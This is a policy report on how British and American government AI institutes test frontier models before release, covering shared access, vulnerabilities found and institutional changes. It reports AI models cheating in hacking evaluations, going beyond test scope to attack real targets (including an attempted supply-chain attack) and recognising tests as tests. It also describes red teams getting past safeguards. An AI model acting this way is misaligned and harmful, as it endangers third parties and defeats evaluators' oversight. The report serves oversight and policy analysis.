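On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of flaws that the institutes had found in its products. These accounts are the best evidence that the testing leads to changes.

Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The institutes tested several versions before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and continued afterwards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the testers found a range of weaknesses before and after deployment. Anthropic patched some individually, but one was serious enough that the company restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of problem.

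The evaluators had much more access than an outside attacker would. Anthropic gave them models with full, partial and no safeguards, along with internal documents on how the safeguards worked. The two sides were in contact every day at critical times.

OpenAI had a similar arrangement with the British institute to test its safeguards against biological misuse. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. The teams met about once a week. The evaluators would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the evaluators would try again. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. Some led to changes in the product, and others to better enforcement or further training of the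 programs that screen conversations. OpenAI wrote that by the end the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger, and that anyone developing a general method of defeating them would probably be noticed and lose their account.

The American institute found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent. It had used early access to learn how the system was built, but did its red teaming on the version customers were already using. Under certain circumstances, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other websites. The evaluators first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, then found an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

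Both companies and the institutes have an interest in showing that voluntary testing works. Neither company published the reports it received, so outsiders can't tell whether either decided not to act on some findings. Still, the companies' accounts are specific, and a company gains little by inventing serious faults in its own product. The accounts also match what the institutes have said. Beaumont wrote that work with the two companies on biosecurity had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities.

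The repairs did not make the safeguards secure. In December 2025 the British institute reported that safeguards had improved but that it could still get past those of every system it had tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). In the government's press release on the same findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan described working with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities "before they are widely used". Anthropic made some of its repairs that early, and OpenAI probably did too, but customers already had ChatGPT Agent before its vulnerabilities were fixed.

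OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaboration can achieve more than single evaluations before a launch. The events of 2025 support this view, though it is also convenient for a company that would rather not delay a launch for testing. Some of the most useful work took months, and the evaluators got better at finding faults as they came to know the systems. They would probably find fewer if a company gave them access only in the week before release.

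### Claude Mythos and the other models of 2026

The models that the institutes test now are far more capable. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking tasks for the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025. The figure is not directly comparable with those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the institute has changed its tasks since 2024 and now gives models much more computing power. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed most tasks meant for people with one to three years of experience.

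An attack may involve dozens of steps across many computers, so success at single tasks doesn't show that a model can carry one out. The British institute therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

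Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. A month later the institute tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

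The simulated networks are easier targets than most real ones, because they have no staff trying to stop the attack and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access, but it could not say how the model would perform against good defences. Performance was still improving when the model reached the evaluators' limit on computing power, so it may be capable of more than the scores show.

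The British institute published these results without saying whether it had tested Mythos Preview before the announcement. The results are good evidence of what the institute can measure, but weaker evidence that the promise of early access was kept.

Anthropic released the next version of the model in two forms. It described Claude Fable 5 as being for general use, with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and hacking, and Mythos 5 as being for a small number of trusted partners, without those safeguards. On 9 June, Xander Davies, who leads the British red team, wrote that his team had got around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking in simple exchanges within a few hours of access, and that after two more days the method sometimes worked for longer tasks (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). The previous year's repairs had evidently not solved the problem, although Davies claimed only "substantial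 progress" towards a method that would work in general.

More capable models have also become harder to test. In July the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Evaluators who look only at the final score may credit a model with a skill it did not use.

A more serious problem arose in an evaluation that began on 25 July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models and another company's had gone beyond the scope of the test in some cases. The British institute's report describes sustained, unauthorised action by AI agents against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a person rejected the code and investigators found no real-world harm.

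The incident revealed behaviour that the evaluators had not set out to measure. They then tested for it, and in September reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict behaviour in the real world. The incident also led both the institute and Anthropic to tighten their security, and Anthropic paused some external evaluations of hacking ability. It later released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the British institute access.

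### The American count of more than 40 evaluations

The American institute has published much less about recent models from American companies. NIST announced in May 2026 that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it did not list the models, give any results or say whether any company had changed a model afterwards.

Even the figure of 40 is hard to interpret. It seems to include tests done after release as well as before, and the institute does test models that anyone can download, including Chinese ones. The institute could also have counted several evaluations of a single model, such as one for hacking and another for biology. Beaumont's figure for Britain, more than 30 by December 2025, is a count of models, so the two numbers do not show which institute has done more.

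Some of the models were still unreleased, which is evidence that companies were sharing them early. A model may be unreleased because its launch is a few weeks away, because the company uses it only internally, or because someone found a problem with it. The last reason would matter most for judging the agreements, but the announcement does not show whether it applied to any of these models.

### Information for governments

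The tests can be useful even if a company repairs nothing. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the institute works with developers to help governments understand the risks and to help the companies improve their security. Beaumont wrote that in 2025 the institute had run exercises and briefings to prepare national security officials and other parts of government for new capabilities. After testing Mythos Preview, the institute advised organisations to install security updates promptly, control who has access to their systems and keep proper logs.

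Early access gives governments more time to prepare. The British institute estimated in July 2026 that leading models with downloadable weights were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. An official who learns what an unreleased closed model can do therefore has perhaps half a year before anyone can download something similar and remove its safeguards. That warning is valuable even if the company ignores every recommendation, and governments need only access to the model to get it, without any power over its release.

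It is harder to find out what governments did with the information. The British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the government will use the published findings to inform policy decisions. The confidential briefings may have had more influence, but outsiders have no good way to measure it.

### Delays and refusals

The main public accounts by the institutes and the companies describe many fixes, but no release that an institute's findings delayed or stopped. There may be cases these accounts don't mention. Several releases in 2026 were delayed or restricted, and the institutes may have played a part in some of those decisions.

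In April, Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive work. In the model's system card, Anthropic gave the large increase in capabilities as its reason. The British results support the decision, but the company made it and did not need the institute's tests to know that the model was good at hacking.

It is less clear whether the British tests led to the restrictions on Fable 5. On 12 June, three days after Davies's post, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models. The timing suggests a connection with the tests, but SiliconANGLE could not establish one and noted a Wall Street Journal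 report that a warning from Amazon had alarmed the department. The head of a cybersecurity company said that the research behind the order was defensive and did not amount to breaking the safeguards (Ma, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, 2026). If the British findings did contribute, this would be the clearest example so far of an institute's work leading to restrictions on a model. However, an American department imposed those restrictions under export law, and the agreements gave the British institute no say in the decision.

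Later that month the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with the government approving access customer by customer. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, attributed the request to security concerns, which evaluators may have raised or merely confirmed. Anthropic imposed the most recent delay itself. On 30 November it postponed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The British institute had encountered such hacking in July, so its findings may well have influenced the decision, although the announcement does not establish that they did.

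Secrecy makes it difficult to find out more. Companies rarely publish their launch dates far in advance, so a company that received a bad report could spend another two weeks on its safeguards without anyone outside noticing. It might later say that it fixed the problem before release without mentioning the delay, and an institute bound by confidentiality could not correct that account. Less information is also coming from the American institute, which had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to ABC News.

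There is some reason to doubt that the secrecy hides many dramatic cases, such as a company holding back a model because of the institute's findings. When MPs pressed Narayan on Britain's lack of power over releases, such an example would have been a very good answer, even without the model's name, but he spoke of the institute's skill instead. This is only weak evidence, because a minister may be unable to mention a case that a company shared in confidence. But the government chose to talk about repairs, which are also what the companies describe.

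## Which models were shared, shared late or not shared

An institute can only influence a release if it gets the model in time, and the British institute rarely did in the first months after Bletchley. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share their models with the institute before release. London-based Google DeepMind was the only leading company that had given it early access.

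Sunak had announced in June 2023 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised access, but OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet kept that promise. In March 2024 Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without leaving time for British tests. Its co-founder Jack Clark said, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult ..." A few months earlier, the institute had announced that it had begun testing models before release, which was probably accurate but may have applied only to Google's models.

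The joint tests of late 2024 illustrate the difficulties of testing before release. A company keeps changing a model until shortly before launch, so evaluators may get an unfinished version, as they did with o1, and have to repeat their tests. Company staff also have to set up the access, answer the evaluators' questions and read their findings in the weeks when they are busiest. These difficulties are real, but Anthropic evidently found a way to manage them, since it gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024, about three months after Claude 3 came out.

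### Releases from June 2024 to summer 2026

Companies usually disclose outside testing in their system cards, which Google and xAI often call model cards. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, regularly compares what the companies disclose in these cards and in their answers to its survey. Many of the entries below come from two of these comparisons, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The best evidence for Gemini 2.5 Pro is what Google told TIME, and the best evidence for Meta's most recent closed model is Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

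In the table, "not named" means the source lists outside testers but not the institute. "Undisclosed" means the company did not identify its testers or did not mention any. A dash means the answer is unclear from the source.

| Model | Release | British institute had it before release | American institute had it before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Yes | No agreement yet | Jackson |
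| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | Yes | Yes | US AISI and UK AISI |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Yes, to test safeguards | Yes, to test safeguards | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Yes, to test safeguards | Yes, to test safeguards | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Yes | Not named | Future of Life Institute |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Tested, timing undisclosed | — | UK AISI |
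| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | Yes | Not named | Future of Life Institute |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Yes, for a compressed period | — | Business and Trade Committee |
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | Yes | US AISI and UK AISI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | Yes | Yes | Future of Life Institute |
| **Google DeepMind** | | | | |
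| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | No, only afterwards | Undisclosed | TIME; Future of Life Institute |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | Yes | — | Parallel Parliament |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early 2026 | Not named | Not named | Future of Life Institute |
| **xAI** | | | | |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Future of Life Institute |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Future of Life Institute |
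| **Meta** | | | | |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Future of Life Institute |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Not named | Not named | Future of Life Institute |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | — | — | Meta |

Of these 19 releases, the British institute had at least 11 in advance and the American institute at least six.

| Company | Releases in the table | Confirmed early access, Britain | Confirmed early access, US |
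|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| xAI | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The companies released other models in these years, so the counts are minimums and don't show what share of its models each company handed over. A company that discloses more will also look better here than one that shares just as much but discloses less.

The Future of Life Institute lists three private testers for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but neither government institute. Yet Narayan told MPs in July 2026 that Britain had evaluated all of Google DeepMind's recent core frontier models well before deployment. If he was right, the British institute very likely had access to this one too, and the disclosures are incomplete. The American institute may also have had access to some of the Anthropic models in the table without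 being listed, because a comparison of nine companies has to condense system cards that can run to hundreds of pages.

Governments are partly responsible for the gaps. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, and gave some of the two institutes' testing as an example. In January 2026, Narayan also refused to say whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had shared their latest models.

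No Microsoft model appears in the table. Herald Business, citing a June 2026 New York Times report, wrote that Microsoft had already submitted its latest models to the American institute, as had OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The article does not identify the models or show whether the institute received them before their public release, but it suggests that the May 2026 agreements came into use quickly.

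### How long the evaluators had

The companies have disclosed little about how long the government institutes had each model. They gave the Future of Life Institute only ranges, and only for the outside evaluator with the longest continuous access. That evaluator could have been a private firm, so the government institutes may have had less time. OpenAI reported two to three weeks for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Google DeepMind reported three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two to three weeks for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

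The British institute got access to an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic released the finished model about five working days later, on 29 September. The evaluators used the time to look for misalignment, which is behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, such as a model acting to preserve itself. A week may well be enough for a test that narrow, but it leaves Anthropic little time to retrain the model if the evaluators find a serious problem.

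The scope of testing also varied between models. According to the Future of Life Institute, American evaluators tested GPT-5.5 on biology and hacking, and British evaluators tested it on hacking. The British institute tested Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and misalignment, and could read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. A "yes" in the table can therefore mean anything from a broad examination by two governments to a week of testing for one kind of risk.

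### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had the best record of any company in Politico's April 2024 report, but in March 2025 it released its most capable model before the British institute had seen it.

Google made a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without a model card. The card was still missing on 9 April, when Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish a report with every major release more powerful than the best existing models. Fortune judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly such a model.

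Google published a card later in the spring, but in late August 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", as Fortune (2025) reported. They argued that the delay broke the commitments Google had made at the Seoul summit. They also complained that the first card was minimal and had no substantive detail about outside evaluations. Google, they said, had refused to confirm whether government bodies such as the AI Security Institute had taken part. They asked for a specific timetable for publishing safety reports on future models. In a statement quoted by TIME, Des Browne, a former defence secretary who signed the letter, warned of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treated their commitments as optional.

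A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson said that its models underwent rigorous checks by the AI Security Institute and other outside testers, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". But Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it on 25 March, although the spokesperson's statement suggested that the institute had tested it before release. Sharing the model late was a more serious problem than the late and thin paperwork that the parliamentarians had mainly complained about.

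The Seoul commitments required companies to report publicly on their models but set no deadline, so Google may have technically complied by publishing its model card some weeks after the release. Its refusal to confirm the institute's involvement is harder to defend, because under the same commitments companies were to explain how outsiders such as governments took part in their risk assessments. Google did not do so for five months.

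Google may also have considered the March version a preview that came before deployment. It told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had used a version labelled "Preview 05-06", a date six weeks after the first release, and it counted their work as testing before deployment. But the public could use the preview, including anyone who wanted its help with something harmful. The distinction would have made sense if only a few trusted customers had had access.

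This was a lapse under the definition used here, which counts access that starts after launch as refusal. Google DeepMind had promised Britain early or priority access in 2023 and, by its own account, had been testing its most capable models with the institute since that November. No binding term required earlier access, and the British government did not publicly object.

Google then returned to its earlier practice, giving the institute Gemini 3 before its release in November 2025, and signed its memorandum with Britain in December. The letter may have contributed, since it made the omission embarrassing, but Google and the British government could equally have been negotiating for months.

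### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report at all. It had made fewer promises than Google. Fortune (2025) noted that xAI had not publicly agreed to the White House commitments, but it had signed the Seoul commitments and so had promised to be open about its models' capabilities and risks. Fortune asked whether a system card existed or would appear, and xAI did not respond.

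Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, which competes with xAI, publicly criticised the release. He acknowledged problems with Google's and OpenAI's safety reports, but said that both companies at least tested their models before deployment and documented what they found. "xAI does not," he wrote, according to Futurism. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was false to say the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities. An anonymous researcher who had tried the model reported finding no meaningful safeguards. xAI had published nothing that could settle the dispute.

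xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, about six weeks after the release. xAI later told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned outside tests as well. By its account, the evaluators had more than five weeks, worked on a version of the model without safety training or filters, and finished before most of xAI's own staff could use Grok 4. On paper those are better terms than OpenAI or Google offered anyone. But xAI did not name the evaluators, so nobody can ask them whether the account is correct or what they found.

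xAI did not name the outside testers of Grok 4, but that does not prove it refused government testing. One of the two institutes could have been among the unnamed testers. That seems unlikely, since xAI had no agreement with the American institute at the time and had good reason to mention a government test when critics were saying it had done none. The card for Grok 4.1 in November did not name any outside testers either.

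xAI has become more open since then, at least about its own tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April 2026, has sections on malicious use, loss of control, hacking, manipulation and weapons of mass destruction. A month later the company signed its agreement with the American institute.

### Meta

When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the American institute in May 2026, Meta became the only major American developer without one. In April it had released Muse Spark, the sort of model that the institute wanted to see. Muse Spark was the first model from Meta's new Superintelligence Labs and, unlike the earlier Llama models, was closed, meaning that Meta did not release the weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* put the model, before safeguards, in the company's "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons. Meta concluded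 that its safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

Meta did let outside organisations test Muse Spark, but it chose them itself and all were private. The Future of Life Institute lists eight, including Apollo Research, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Deloitte. Some had access to a version of the model without safety training. Apollo found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. Meta published this finding, although it cast some doubt on the company's own results.

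In late June the New York Times revealed that the Trump administration had been pressing Meta, in emails, to submit its most capable models for review. Meta spokesperson Francis Brennan told the newspaper that the company shared the administration's goal of American leadership in "robust and secure frontier AI", was working through the details and hoped to sign soon, according to Quartz (2026). The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026) described this as pressure without a penalty. It added that the administration had just shown with Anthropic's models that it could intervene in a product already on the market, so asking Meta was the gentler option.

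On 9 July, about two weeks after the report, Meta launched its next release, Muse Spark 1.1, without waiting for an agreement. It opened the model to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools. The new version solved 93% of a public set of hacking challenges at the first attempt, up from 65%, and Meta could no longer rule out that without safeguards it would reach the "high risk" category for hacking too. Meta gave "a small set of external users" controlled access before the launch. Its account of the release decision did not identify these users, who could have included government evaluators.

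Meta remained in contact with the administration and attended a White House meeting on 4 August at which officials and companies went over the draft testing framework (Fortune, 2026). Six days later it launched Muse Glimmer, a family of open-source models, while Mark Zuckerberg gave a round of interviews stressing competition with Chinese developers, according to *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly applies only to closed models that are state of the art and present a risk to national security, though a person familiar with the briefing told Fortune (2026) that officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "risk to national security". If the framework does cover only closed models, Meta could join it and still release Muse Glimmer and its open-source successors without first giving the government access.

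It is unclear whether Meta had signed an agreement by the end of August. Meta had never promised the American institute early access and had not made a practice of giving it, so its conduct toward that institute was not a lapse. The case shows that a large company could stay outside the American arrangements for almost two years, release increasingly capable models, and face nothing worse than emails and an unflattering newspaper story.

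### Why companies shared some models and not others

Before May 2026, the American institute was far more likely to test a company's models if the company had an agreement. All six confirmed early tests in the table were of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had signed in August 2024. None were of models from Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. An agreement gives both sides a contact, a procedure and usually a confidentiality contract, and without these it is hard to hand over an unreleased model at short notice. But the companies that signed first were probably also the most willing to be tested, so the agreements may reflect that willingness more than they caused it.

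Agreements appear to have mattered less in Britain. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both gave Britain early access well before they signed their published memoranda. Britain seems to have relied on habit and on personal contacts between researchers. That was enough for most releases, but Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro before sharing it, even though it already had a working relationship with Britain.

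Launch schedules are the best explanation for short and late access. Clark's remark supports this, as do the unfinished version of o1, the week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the compressed testing of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Launch schedules are a weaker excuse for giving no access at all. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely. A model ready for employees is usually good enough for evaluators to start testing, even if they have to repeat some tests later. Companies could therefore give the institutes more time without delaying a launch if they were willing to give them access at the same stage as their own staff.

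Security is a more respectable reason for not sharing a model, since a leaked frontier model could be worth billions to a competitor and would be dangerous in the hands of criminals. The Next Web suggested that Meta's heavy spending gave it a motive to protect its newest designs, and mentioned a breach that had put some of its training secrets at risk. But evaluators normally use a model through an API, sending questions to the company's computers and receiving answers, so the weights never leave the company. Meta and xAI both said they had given outside testers versions without safety training, which are the most dangerous to share, so they can hardly have regarded all outside access as too risky. Security became a much stronger argument after the incident of July 2026, when models under evaluation attacked real targets. It was one reason Anthropic paused some outside tests before it withheld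 a model from Britain that September.

A shortage of staff at the institutes is a less convincing explanation. The British institute was still small early in 2024 and could not have tested every model thoroughly, which may help explain why it examined some models for only one or two kinds of risk. But nothing suggests that an institute turned down Claude 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Muse Spark after being offered the model in time. Politico's report was about companies that had not shared their models, and in 2026 it was the American government that was chasing Meta.

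No company risked a penalty for skipping tests, including those that shared nearly everything, so the lack of a penalty can't explain why some shared more than others. It does help explain why a company in a hurry could put testing last. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a British government test and signed a broader partnership with that government nine months later. xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, and the American institute signed an agreement with it the following May. Both governments had good reason to bring these companies in and little to gain from punishing them, but other companies watching would have learned that they could skip a test and still sign a later agreement.

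## New names, narrower tasks and less independence

While companies were deciding which models to share, both governments changed the institutes that were supposed to test them. Since early 2025 both institutes have narrowed the range of risks they cover, but only the American one has also lost much of its independence, and it has far less capacity than its British counterpart. Range, capacity and independence can change separately, and a new name is a poor guide to any of them. An institute can drop some risks and still test for the rest very well, keep its full list of risks without the money and people to cover it, or have a long list and excellent staff but no freedom to report what they find.

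### Britain's change from safety to security

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah's committee that "security" better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. DSIT (2025) called the change a "reset" in its press release.

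The department said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to Computer Weekly. But The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Kyle insisted its work "won't change". The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the institute was already doing very little on bias.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" that bias had been explicitly excluded. He said the government had earlier promised to tackle a range of harms to people and society through its own institute, and it was unclear whether it still had a plan for them. This is a fair complaint about the government as a whole. Losing the work on bias matters less for early access, because outside researchers can study bias in a model that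 is already on sale, without any secret knowledge. Early access is much more valuable for a model that might help someone make a weapon.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, worried instead about the UK institute's new partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, it took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, where the models' weaknesses could endanger national security.

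Kyle's examples were all of people misusing AI. None was of a model acting against its operators' wishes, a risk that had been among the institute's first priorities in 2023. The institute has continued to study it. A parliamentary question of March 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, refers to its research on whether AI could evade human control and on how prone models are to "misaligned actions". In June, according to Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was looking closely at alignment and that the government particularly supported this work. The institute's September report on GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks dealt with the same risk.

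Testing of frontier models also continued without a visible break. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the testing since November 2023 as a single programme covering areas critical to national security and public safety. Even some research on society continued, since the May 2026 agreement with Microsoft covers how chatbots behave with people in sensitive situations. Kyle's claim that nothing would change was too strong, but it was nearly true of the tests that depend on early access.

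### The British institute's money, staff and ties to government

The British institute has become much larger than its American counterpart. The American institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, which would put the British figure at roughly $80 million. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put American funding that year at about $15 million because of a temporary loan, and British funding at almost six times as much, or a little under $90 million. It also reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff.

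The difference probably shows in the results. Transformer reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. System cards are an imperfect measure, because an evaluator may ask a company to keep its findings private. The American institute had shown a year earlier that it could find serious faults, when it discovered the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

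The British institute is part of a government department and has never been formally independent of ministers. Its senior staff also have close ties to the rest of the state. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. Transformer reported that the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also served as the prime minister's AI adviser. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to the work of regulators, so it has some influence over policy despite having no regulatory powers.

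In practice, the AI Security Institute still publishes a good deal, including material that reflects badly on it. In the summer of 2026, its website carried new research on evaluation methods and a report on the July hacking incident in one of its own tests. Ministers do withhold some information, as Narayan did when he declined to say which companies had shared their models, but there is no sign that they have stopped the institute from reporting its research.

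The institute's place in government became less certain in July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband its parent department, DSIT. A new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade would take over. According to Computer Weekly, Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, warned in the House of Lords that such a reorganisation would take 12 months. He called that "an eternity in AI", compared it to three generations of frontier models, and asked for reassurance that the institute could keep its momentum. The institute was still testing and publishing in September. But Parliament has never given it the permanent legal footing that the government promised in January 2025, and ministers could reorganise or shrink it without passing a law.

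### The American institute's new tasks

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order, which had required companies developing the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. NIST could keep the institute running without the order, but the institute lost its political backing, and its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. Axios later wrote that the institute changed significantly at the start of Trump's term and that observers expected it to turn from AI safety to speeding up AI development.

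Under Lutnick's statement of June 2025, the institute would concentrate more on the potential of commercial AI but continue to test systems for safety and vulnerabilities, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). It would stay within NIST and become industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research, according to a summary by NIST (2025).

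The institute was to focus on "demonstrable risks" that mattered to national security, such as those from cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems. The word "demonstrable" could exclude risks such as a model escaping its developers' control, which in 2025 was much harder to demonstrate than a model's ability to find flaws in software. But the list began with "such as", so the institute could still study such a risk once it had evidence. By 2026 it had published research on models that cheat in tests.

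Lutnick also told the institute to represent American interests abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help ensure American dominance of international standards, according to the list reproduced by SSTI, an organisation that promotes science-based economic development. These duties could conflict with the institute's partnership with Britain. If Parliament required companies to submit their models for testing before release, the American institute might have to oppose the law while working with the British evaluators who carried it out.

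America's AI Action Plan gave the institute more work in July 2025. *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*, an entry on the reference website Longterm Wiki, counts 17 tasks in the plan. NIST noted that one was to collaborate with leading American developers. Another was to study Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish the results "as appropriate".

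Chinese models then became the main subject of the institute's published evaluations. It reported on models from DeepSeek in September 2025 and again in May 2026. In between, it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but found it lagged behind the leading American models.

NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) shows how useful this work can be. NIST found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and that its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. It seemed harder to manipulate than other Chinese models with downloadable weights, but NIST noted that anyone running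 such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

These reports help governments judge how long only a few companies will have a dangerous capability. They are also easier to publish than reports on unreleased American models. The institute needs no agreement with a Chinese company to test a model that anyone can download, and it doesn't risk losing early access by embarrassing the developer. But the public can't learn from these reports whether Anthropic or OpenAI kept a promise.

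### The second American renaming

The second new name came from a change of vocabulary across the federal government. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. The next day, IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reported his announcement, in which he also backed self-regulation by the industry. NIST's general page on the technology, which dates from 2017 and which NIST last edited on 30 September, is titled *Super intelligence*. The institute was using its new name by 12 October, so it was renamed within two weeks of the order. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, noted that some experts considered the term more aspirational than accurate.

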